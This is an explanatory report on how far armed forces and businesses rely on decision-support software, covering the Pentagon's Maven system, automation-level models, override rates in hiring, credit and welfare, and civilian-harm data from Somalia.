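# Reliance on decision-support systems in war and business

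## What is a decision-support system, and what does it leave to people?

A decision-support system is software that informs, ranks, scores or recommends, while a person formally makes the decision. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, employers to sort candidates, hospitals to spot patients who are getting worse, and armed forces to find and choose targets. The approver is the person who makes the decision after seeing the output, such as a loan officer, nurse or commander. An approver can spend an hour studying a page of figures or just click once to approve a decision that the software has already written out.

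Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the word "support" implies the software always strengthens the person's part in the decision, although in many cases the software seems to weaken it. The definition above assumes neither effect and specifies only who signs off on the decision.

### From laundry equipment to language models

Nobody knows for certain which decision-support system came first. In *What was the first computerized decision support system (DSS)?*, Power considers several candidates, including the program that helped CBS predict the 1952 US presidential election, and favours SAGE, the computer network used for North American air defence.

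The theory came out of business schools. According to Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, in 1966 Michael Scott Morton, then a doctoral student at Harvard, had marketing and production managers plan the output of laundry equipment at a screen with a light pen. Five years later, in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971), Scott Morton and his colleague Anthony Gorry set out which decisions suited such a tool. They took from the economist Herbert Simon the idea that a decision has three phases: finding the problem, designing possible answers and choosing one. If rules can handle all three, the problem is structured and a computer can deal with it alone. Their example is simple stock control, where stock falls below a set point, a formula gives the quantity to reorder, and the choice follows automatically. If rules can handle only one or two of the phases,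 the problem is semi-structured. They saw the most promise in these problems, where a manager at a terminal would supply the judgement that the program lacked. Their working paper calls the tools for less structured problems "management decision systems". By Power's account, the version they published later that year was the first to use the term "decision support system".

The tools of the 1970s mostly ran on rules that people wrote by hand. MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, used such rules to help physicians diagnose blood diseases. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe the early systems as intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added more knowledge of the field. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input, and a patient reader can trace why. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the simple military example of a formula that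 calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed.

Machine learning replaced many of the hand-written rules with patterns that software extracts from large amounts of data. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began with drone footage, is an example. Such a system can recognise a tank or a likely defaulter without anyone having to write down what one looks like, but it is often hard to follow how it gets from input to output. Large language models have since added the ability to draft text, and Wood and colleagues note that vendors now advertise them for writing briefings and reports.

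In 1971, Gorry and Morton suggested that for problems that were hard to find but easy to solve, a person and a machine should search together and the machine should then choose. Today, software that looks for targets or fraud usually does the searching and leaves the choice to a person.

### How much an output settles

In a 1980 study, Steven Alter sorted 56 systems into seven types, from "file drawer" systems that only fetch data to models that suggest a specific decision. Recent military writing tends to divide them more coarsely into systems that describe, predict or prescribe. Neither classification quite shows how much of the decision is still open when the output reaches the approver, so the table orders outputs by that, with invented but ordinary examples.

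| Output | In business | In war | Left to the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed facts | A borrower's payment history | Vehicles on a map | Interpreting the facts, thinking of options, choosing |
| A score | A number for the likelihood of repayment | A number for how closely someone's phone use resembles a courier's | Judging what the number means and how high is high enough |
| A ranked list | 200 job applicants in order of fit | Possible targets in order of priority | Deciding how far down to read, and whom or what to pick |
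| One recommended option | "Refuse this claim" | One target with a suggested munition | Accepting it or looking for something better |
| A default | A payout already filled in on the form | A weapon already filled in on the attack plan | Noticing a reason to change it |
| A drafted decision | A refusal letter, complete with reasons | A written order | Reading it and signing |

Everything below the first row is a recommendation in the broad sense: an output that points to a choice.

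A score alone does little to determine a decision. The US National Security Agency's Skynet programme reportedly scored people in Pakistan from their phone metadata, giving high scores to suspected terrorist couriers. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the programme was probably only one part of how the United States identified targets. A score has more influence once someone sets a threshold above which the system flags a person, object or case. An approver may then never see the people who score below it.

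Overriding a recommendation, which means making a decision that departs from it, takes more effort further down the table. With a ranked list, picking the fourth option is as easy as picking the first. With a default, the recommendation takes effect unless the approver acts to change it. A drafted decision comes with its own reasons, so an approver who disagrees has to find better ones and write them down, perhaps with many more drafts waiting.

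This ordering applies only to what an output explicitly decides. For example, a map that omits a clinic can affect the outcome more than a recommendation that the approver has time to question.

### Four stages of automation

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that classifies automation by the stage of work rather than by the output. It divides a task that people and machines share into four stages, which loosely follow the way people process information: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, so asking how autonomous a system is overall is not very useful.

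When someone applies for a loan, software can fetch the applicant's accounts and credit history, estimate the probability of default and propose a refusal. A loan officer then sends the letter. The software does almost all of the gathering, analysing and choosing, but none of the carrying out is automated. A targeting system can divide the work the same way. It collects drone footage and phone locations, picks out what looks like a command post and proposes an attack on it, and a crew then fires the weapon. Armed forces often describe their decisions with a very similar sequence, the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Wood and colleagues place decision support in the first three steps of that loop.

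The model's stage of choosing uses a ten-step scale from earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At the bottom the computer offers no help. Higher up it lists the options, narrows them to a few, then suggests one. At the fifth step it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts, and at the tenth it acts and ignores the person. Approval is therefore a step in the middle of this scale rather than a separate stage of the model, and most of what people would ordinarily call deciding can happen, or fail to happen, before that step.

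The model describes who does what well, but it may not predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with their fellow researcher Kaber that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move from artificial set-ups towards the problems of real operating environments.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, goes further and criticises the idea that people and machines have fixed strengths that a designer can divide between them. When a machine takes over a task, it changes the tasks that remain. A person who used to search now has to monitor the machine's search, and people have a long record of being bad at monitoring. In her view, the capacity to decide and act arises in the interaction between person and machine, so examining each separately won't reveal it. If that is right,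 we learn little about how much a person contributed from knowing that they carried out the fourth stage.

### Where support ends

An autonomous weapon automates the fourth stage as well. Once someone has activated it, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares such weapons with decision support across the targeting cycle, the military sequence of finding, checking, approving, attacking and assessing a target. It divides the cycle into four phases: setting the goals, listing targets and choosing the means, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and feed back into one another. Autonomous weapons belong only to the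 third phase, while decision support can appear in any of the four, although Blanchard and Bruun think its use for setting goals is still more an aspiration than a reality.

They also find that when a decision-support system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, somebody has to believe it and act on it before harm is done, whereas an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake attacks unless something stops it.

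Businesses also let systems make decisions autonomously, as with the stock order of 1971 or an online loan refusal that no employee sees. The line between support and autonomy matters in law for both attacks and loans, but changing a system's mode can be enough to cross it. In the manual mode of the American Patriot air-defence system, an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command can determine what kind of system it is more than anything intrinsic to the machine does. Military writers often describe this difference by the person's place in a "loop". A person in the loop must authorise the attack, a person on the loop supervises and may have a short time to veto it, and a weapon with the person off the loop needs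 no human involvement.

These definitions settle the easy cases, but a target list that a commander approves is a borderline one. It counts as support because no attack takes place without the commander's consent. The commander can strike off a wrong name if the file shows what is wrong with it. Noticing what the list leaves out is much harder. Blanchard and Bruun mention that such systems are meant to spare people the manual review of intelligence and free them for higher-order thinking. This is a benefit when there is far more material than anyone could read, but the commander would have needed that material to find the list's mistakes.

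Reliance is the degree to which the final decision depends on the system's output. A loan officer who has followed a credit score in all of ten thousand applications seems to rely on it totally, and the bank could remove the officer without any applicant noticing a difference. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing such a score can itself amount to an automated decision. But perfect agreement does not prove that the officer's approval is a formality, because the officer may read every file and find the score right every time.

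We can tell a careful lender from a passive one only by looking at files in which the score is wrong. A lender who follows the wrong score shows automation bias, which means relying on a system too much, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it failed to flag. Bode describes the underlying tendency as trusting a system's output more than one's own critical thinking, and notes that it grows under pressure and stress. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. A lender who overrides the score every week is therefore not necessarily a better lender, because some of those overrides may be mistakes.

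The definition is hardest to apply when an alert system stays silent. Suppose a hospital system scores every patient each hour and calls a nurse when the score passes 80. A patient who scores 79 triggers no call, so the nurse has no recommendation to accept or override. Nobody decided to leave this patient alone, except perhaps the person who chose 80 as the threshold a year earlier. In terms of the four stages, the process ended with the machine's analysis, and no person made a choice. The case also doesn't fit the idea that harm requires somebody to accept a false output and act on it, because here the harm comes from nobody acting. Most people would still call the software decision support, with some justification, because the nurse can check on the patient at any time, although without a call she has no particular reason to.

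The commander, the lender and the nurse could each have acted differently, but to know that they should, each would have needed information that was not on the screen. If the system has shaped everything a person sees, it is unclear what it means to say that the person decides.

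## How far do armed forces rely on these systems?

American commanders now get much of their information through a single program, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the Pentagon. It has more than 100,000 users, and US forces used it to choose targets in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Most of the published numbers about it come from the officials who run it or from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist whose 2026 book on the project draws on more than 200 interviews.

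### From a drone feed to an attack

Maven starts by collecting data from more than 179 feeds, by Manson's count in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications among them. The software then fuses the feeds by putting them all on one map, where a user can switch each kind of data on or off.

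Computer-vision algorithms search the images for objects such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stores. Each detection records only that an algorithm has identified a certain kind of object in a certain place. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated how a detection becomes a proposed target. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), three mouse clicks create the detection and move it into a workflow. The software then suggests courses of action, including which unit is best placed to strike, from which direction and with what munition. A person picks one and sends it on. After the attack, Maven can review the damage reports and draw up a new list of targets.

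A commander has to approve a target before anyone fires. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, and Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report that tportal relayed in Croatian. Public descriptions give far more detail about the clicks in the software than about the approval. They don't show how long a commander spends on a target or whether the commander ever opens the original images. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" and that viewers had wrongly concluded from it that AI was running the war.

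### From drone video to a standard tool

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts were spending up to 16 hours a day watching drone video and missing things as they tired. The first algorithms only picked out objects in the footage. Google, the original contractor, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, according to Newsmax.

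In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for Maven, which at first covered five of the military's eleven combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

That same month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) explains that this gives the system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. According to Palantir, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's part of Maven had already held this status since 2023,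 so the order was less of a turning point than it sounds. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks it was mainly an instruction to the armed services to start organising training and maintenance.

The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps then signed an agreement opening Maven to all its commands from 1 October. But these figures count everyone who uses Maven for any purpose. The Marines also file routine situation reports through it, so many of the 100,000 may never use it for targeting.

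The systems that Maven has replaced are probably better evidence of reliance. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports Stanley's claim that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Staff who used to compare several screens can now look at one, which saves time and must prevent some mistakes. But if the fused map contains an old entry, staff may no longer have a second screen to check it against.

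A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that units might start directing attacks from Maven, instead of using it to generate targets for people to review. The official thought that would be "a big deal".

### What language models added

In late 2024 the Pentagon added Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven. Klare reports that commanders can now ask for a list of, say, radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance, and get a new list within minutes of an attack. Users can type requests in ordinary language, so they don't need specialist training. According to Military Times, Claude also drafts a legal justification for each strike. This makes its output close to a drafted decision, which is the kind of output that takes the most effort to override. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use, and has recruited OpenAI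 and other companies to replace it.

Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. She also describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is only one person's experience, and his clicks may have come well before any commander's approval.

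Officials and journalists have published several other numbers about the Iran war, and they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 a day, later 5,000 | Targets Maven could process, before and after language models | Manson, via GZERO Media |
| Over 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran | The Washington Post, via Military Times |
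| Over 2,000 in the first 96 hours | Targets struck in Iran after identification with Maven | Defense Department officials, via Terrill |
| 300 to 500 a day | Pace of strikes after three weeks | Center for Strategic and International Studies, via Newsmax |
| Over 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in Iran | The White House, via Klare |

The White House total works out at about 340 strikes a day. Maven's stated capacity of 5,000 targets a day, or one every 17 seconds, was nearly fifteen times that. Manson's capacity figure is for what the system could do, and it isn't clear what "processing" a target includes, so the difference doesn't show that people looked at 5,000 proposals a day and turned down most of them.

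The strike counts also do not show how many targets the software found. Military Times credits Maven with "hundreds" of coordinates in the first 24 hours, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. If both numbers are right, other sources supplied many of that day's targets. Fixed sites such as headquarters and air bases had probably been on file for years.

### Planning, cargo and reports

Much of the recent growth is outside targeting. Stanley told Harper's audience in September that the Pentagon was already "really good" at tactical uses and that his job had shifted to supply chains. The most detailed example is the US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. Its data specialists built about 33 applications inside Maven in the first two weeks of the Iran war, and about half are still in use, an official told DefenseScoop in an interview relayed by The Vanguard USA's *Transcom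 built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One application picks out diplomatic cables that might affect access to bases or airspace. Another summarises the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five person-hours. Nobody has independently checked these numbers.

A summary like this affects decisions even though it makes no recommendations. Staff who spent five hours on the old summary had read its source material, and could say so if the commander asked about something they had left out.

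### Other armed forces

A volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, started Ukraine's Delta system, and the government approved it for use across the armed forces in February 2023. Delta gathers reports from drones, satellites, sensors and observers on a map that soldiers can open on an ordinary laptop or tablet. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that Avengers, an AI tool that works alongside Delta, was recognising about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video. The ministry has an interest in reporting a high number, and it gave no error rate.

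Some Ukrainian manufacturers are more cautious. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front, because both sides camouflage their equipment. His company and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to the outlet leave the final decision to strike to an operator. Matviyuk thought the software would do better against fixed, uncamouflaged sites, and many targets in Iran are of this kind.

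NATO's communications agency bought a version of Maven for the alliance's military command in March 2025. Britain's Strategic Defence Review, published that June, promised a "digital targeting web" linking sensors to weapons by 2027. Israel has used two systems, Lavender and the Gospel, to propose people and buildings in Gaza as targets.

Evidence about China concerns plans more than use. The Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress on China's armed forces describes "multi-domain precision warfare", in which commanders would use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and then strike them. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviews Chinese-language articles by the country's defence experts, many of whom worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Neither source shows how often Chinese officers rely on such systems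 today.

### How well does Maven work?

The best-known claim about Maven's performance comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps estimated that, with Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the efficiency of the roughly 2,000-person cell that the United States ran during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The estimate compares exercises with a war, and it concerns how much work a cell gets through. If it holds, about 1,980 fewer people are in a position to notice a mistake, although most of the 2003 staff presumably spent their time passing on information rather than questioning it.

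The only widely quoted comparison of Maven's accuracy with that of human analysts is old. Military Times repeats Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The first models did worse, according to Manson's book, correctly detecting fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%.

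Armed forces could have good reason to use a tool that is less accurate than their analysts. Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear in a day's video and the analysts have time to look at 300. At 84% accuracy, they get 252 right. The software looks at all 1,000 and gets 600 right, but it also gets 400 wrong, compared with the analysts' 48, and someone has to catch those errors later. A single accuracy percentage also doesn't show how many errors are missed tanks and how many are tractors mistaken for tanks, which could endanger the people on them.

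These figures predate the addition of Claude, and today's algorithms may be much better. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in Iran, and no newer accuracy figure seems to be public. An approver also can't rely on the system's confidence rating alone. A general told Defense One that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%.

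Even a system that recognised every object correctly would leave open the hardest question, which is whether the people it detects are fighters. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an attack on a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on Islamic State's leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected the vehicle after human observers had missed it, and the ground commander called in the attack. The survivor, Barakat, said that he and his friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Two of them died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. By the measure in the 2024 report, Maven succeeded here, because there really was a vehicle.

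### Civilian deaths in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars published together in November 2026, is mainly about Somalia. It is the most direct attempt so far to see what happened to civilians when Maven arrived. Shabibi reports that US special forces at Somalia's Baledogle airbase received the software in December 2017. He compares the two years before that date with the two years after, using Airwars' records of alleged US strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts, and dividing them gives the last row of the table.

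| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, but mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from strikes becoming deadlier on average. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to roughly 31 in 153. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

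Maven could still have caused the extra strikes. Shabibi points out that the increase fits its purpose, which was to find more targets faster. He also names other causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules were looser, and officers lower down the chain of command could approve strikes.

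The timing favours the rules as an explanation. The War Horse, also citing Airwars data, reports 19 strikes for 2016. If both counts use the same criteria, about 45 of the 64 strikes in the "before" period took place in 2017, so the pace had more than doubled before US forces in Somalia had the software. The Obama administration had also already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, during the "before" period, to include protecting African troops.

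Later events point the same way. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 in Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by three quarters under Biden while Maven was still present, which suggests that its presence alone is not enough to drive up their number. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises a wider investigation of 884 air operations in four countries that also linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm a commander may accept.

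The death counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that the US campaign there has killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths. A comparison over time can still be valid if local reporting of deaths stayed about equally thorough, but this is hard to check in territory that the armed group al-Shabab controls.

It is also unclear which of the 153 later strikes involved Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. One of these strikes, in 2018, killed at least three civilians, including a woman and her four-year-old daughter. The Intercept (2023) attributed that strike to confirmation bias among the Americans involved, who looked for evidence of what they already believed, as people did long before they had software.

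Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His data support that, but they could not have shown a reduction in harm because looser rules could easily have hidden it. Some advocates for civilians still expect a benefit. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict sees AI as a possible way for militaries to improve their record. If the Pentagon published which strikes used Maven, researchers could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules, though they would still have to allow for commanders turning to Maven in harder cases.

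## How far do companies and public bodies rely on them?

In a Census Bureau survey conducted between 19 October and 1 November 2026, 24.2% of American businesses said they used AI in at least one part of their work, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Adoption figures like this can overstate reliance in some businesses and miss it in others, because they measure whether a business uses AI rather than whether it relies on AI to make decisions. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts as a user, just like a bank that uses AI to score every borrower. A lender that decides most of its loans with a simple scoring formula from the 1990s might truthfully answer that it doesn't use AI.

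### Counting the users

The Census figures have risen quickly, but the Bureau has also changed its question. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in September 2025, about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% by early October. Before November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about "any of its business functions", which also covers accounts, recruitment and planning, so only the February and early October figures come from the same question. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of a presidential order. The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

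Finance uses AI more than most sectors. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts AI use in finance and insurance at 33.9% in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% nationally. In health care and social assistance, AI use rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. For the British economy as a whole, CMS's *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026) cites official statistics showing that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in mid-2026, up from 12% in late 2023.

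Other surveys give much higher numbers, often because they measure something different. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three measures from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI in the Census survey, about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of business leaders gave a figure of about 78%. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Census survey counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a bank with 40,000 employees. The Atlanta survey weights firms by number of employees, so if an executive says the bank uses AI, all 40,000 employees are counted, including loan officers who may never use it.

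Estimates also depend on who collects the data. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* cites a figure of 66% for small businesses from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In the Census data, the figure is between 21% and 24% for every size class below 50 employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure apparently comes from the payments firm Ramp, whose customers may well be keener on new software than most businesses.

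Surveys of executives often come from companies that sell AI or advice about it. The best known is by the consultancy McKinsey, which questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Half of those who used AI in their own work said it helped them make better decisions. Few survey results concern decisions, and in this one people rated their own, with no check against outcomes. About 72% of those who answered the question were executives or senior managers, so we can learn little from it about the recruiters or claims handlers who approve recommendations all day.

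### What the systems produce and who approves it

The outputs in the table are typical ones, and individual products differ.

| Use | Usual output | Approver | How often people follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A score or ranked shortlist | Recruiter or hiring manager | No general rate, though managers do sometimes override test scores |
| Managing staff | Schedules, targets, performance ratings | Line manager | No rate, though most managers think the tools improve their decisions |
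| Credit | A probability of default, or "approve", "refuse" or "refer" | Loan officer, mainly for referred cases | Clear-cut cases often have no approver |
| Insurance | A price, a fraud flag or a proposed decision on a claim | Underwriter, claims handler or medical reviewer | No general rate, and patients have disputed some claim reviews in court |
| Medicine | An alert, a risk score or a marked-up scan | Nurse or doctor | Doctors dismiss many drug-safety alerts |
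| Pricing and supply | A forecast, price or order quantity | Planner or store manager, if anyone | Planners often adjust forecasts by hand |
| Executive strategy | An analysis, a set of options or a drafted plan | Executive or board | Usually no record to count |
| Benefits | A fraud score or a category of support | Caseworker | Almost always, in one Polish system |
| Child protection | A risk score for a reported family | Hotline worker or supervisor | About two thirds of the time, in one American county |
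| Bail | Scores for missing court or being rearrested, sometimes with suggested conditions | Judge | Judges in several American studies often departed from it |

Few figures have been published on how often staff overrule these systems, and they vary widely. From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the group, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug-safety alerts in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers see a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of child neglect. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon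 University found that the workers disagreed with the score about a third of the time.

None of these rates represents a whole field, and the first two are old. Part of the difference between them probably comes from the effort an override takes. A doctor can dismiss an alert with one click, whereas a Polish clerk had to change the category the computer had assigned. Some overrides are also right, as when a doctor dismisses a warning about two drugs that her patient has safely taken together for years.

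In hiring, even a complete log of overrides could understate how much a company relies on its software. Suppose software ranks 200 applicants, and a manager reads the top ten and turns down four of them. She seems to have overridden 40% of the recommendations, but the company rejected the other 190 applicants without opening their files. Across all 200, the decisions match the ranking 98% of the time. The same can happen in lending when a bank automatically accepts applicants with the highest scores, refuses those with the lowest and sends only the rest to a loan officer. The officer may often disagree with the software while the bank still follows it for nearly every customer.

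The largest survey of managers who work with such tools comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which questioned more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* defines algorithmic management as technology that fully or partly automates managers' traditional tasks. By that definition, 90% of firms in the United States had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition is very broad, since the software doesn't have to use AI and a program that only records working time qualifies.

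Tools that evaluate workers are closer to decision support, and they are much rarer outside the United States. On average, 35% of firms in the four European countries had one, as did 11% in Japan. American firms used them about as much as any other kind of tool. Across all six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% used it to punish poor performance. Firms seem warier of these tools when the decision could reduce someone's pay or end their job, although regulation and staff resistance may explain part of the gap.

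Sixty percent of the managers who used the tools thought their decisions had improved. They credited better information, greater speed and, more surprisingly, more autonomy. Nearly two thirds also had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, at 28%, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. Acting on a recommendation without understanding its logic comes close to simply trusting it, although a manager might have learned from experience when the software tends to be right.

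In *AI Adoption Research*, a UK government survey, 84% of businesses that used AI said its outputs or decisions had at least some human input or checking. The other 16% therefore reported none or gave no clear answer. The checking could range from reworking every output to glancing at a few each week.

The Census survey leaves out courts, welfare offices and child-protection agencies, so most of what we know about public bodies comes from individual programmes, such as those in Poland and Pennsylvania. These tend to be the ones that attracted researchers or critics, and systems that drew less attention may work differently.

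### Why organisations adopt them

Many of these organisations have more cases than their staff can read. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. Reading them at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, a day's work for 21 people. If software proposes a decision on each claim and a handler confirms it in one minute, two or three people are enough. The saving comes entirely from reading less, so the insurer would lose it if the handlers studied every file. The insurer could keep some of the saving by having them study only the doubtful claims, as long as the software is good at picking those out.

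About 80% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations wanted efficiency gains from AI, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as in 2025. Some reported savings in particular functions, most often supply chains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Most of these results concern AI in general, so they may not show whether a particular system, such as a credit score, is profitable or useless.

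Consistency is another attraction, and the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) lists it among the potential benefits, along with more objective decisions. Two loan officers can disagree about the same file, whereas a scoring formula gives the same result every time. But if the formula misjudges people who have recently moved house, it makes the same mistake with all of them. An employer that buys software for consistency also has a reason to discourage overrides, because each one makes decisions less uniform. Managers in the United States commonly told the OECD that the software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

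A scoring system can also leave a record that lets auditors look up an applicant's score, the threshold on that day and the name of the person who signed. This record is good evidence of what the software produced, but much weaker evidence of what the approver thought. Unless the system also logs the time spent on each file, auditors cannot distinguish an approval after ten minutes of reading from one after two seconds.

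European data-protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, which gives organisations a reason to have a person sign off, even if they expect that person to change almost nothing. It is hard to know how often this is the main motive, since few organisations would admit to it. Many have better reasons for keeping a person involved, such as catching errors or having someone who can explain a refusal to a customer.

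### Advice from a general chatbot

A credit-scoring system only estimates credit risk, whereas managers can ask a language model anything, including whom to promote, whether to close a branch or how to justify a dismissal. They can also use a personal account that their employer doesn't know about.

People who make or prepare decisions are among the most frequent users of generative AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds the highest rates of use in management and professional occupations, especially in business, finance and computing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of the American firms that have adopted AI use it for strategy and business development. About 18% of firms had adopted it, so this is roughly 8% of all firms. Only about one business in ten answered the survey, and "strategy"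 could include both minor tasks, such as editing a slide, and major decisions, such as choosing a market.

Executives still spend little time with these tools, averaging 1.5 hours a week in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese trade report on the same survey, 28% never used AI and 41% used it for up to an hour a week. If the average includes non-users, the remaining 31% must average at least three and a half hours. Hours are a poor measure of reliance, however, because an executive can ask in five minutes whether to close a factory and spend the rest of the week acting on the answer.

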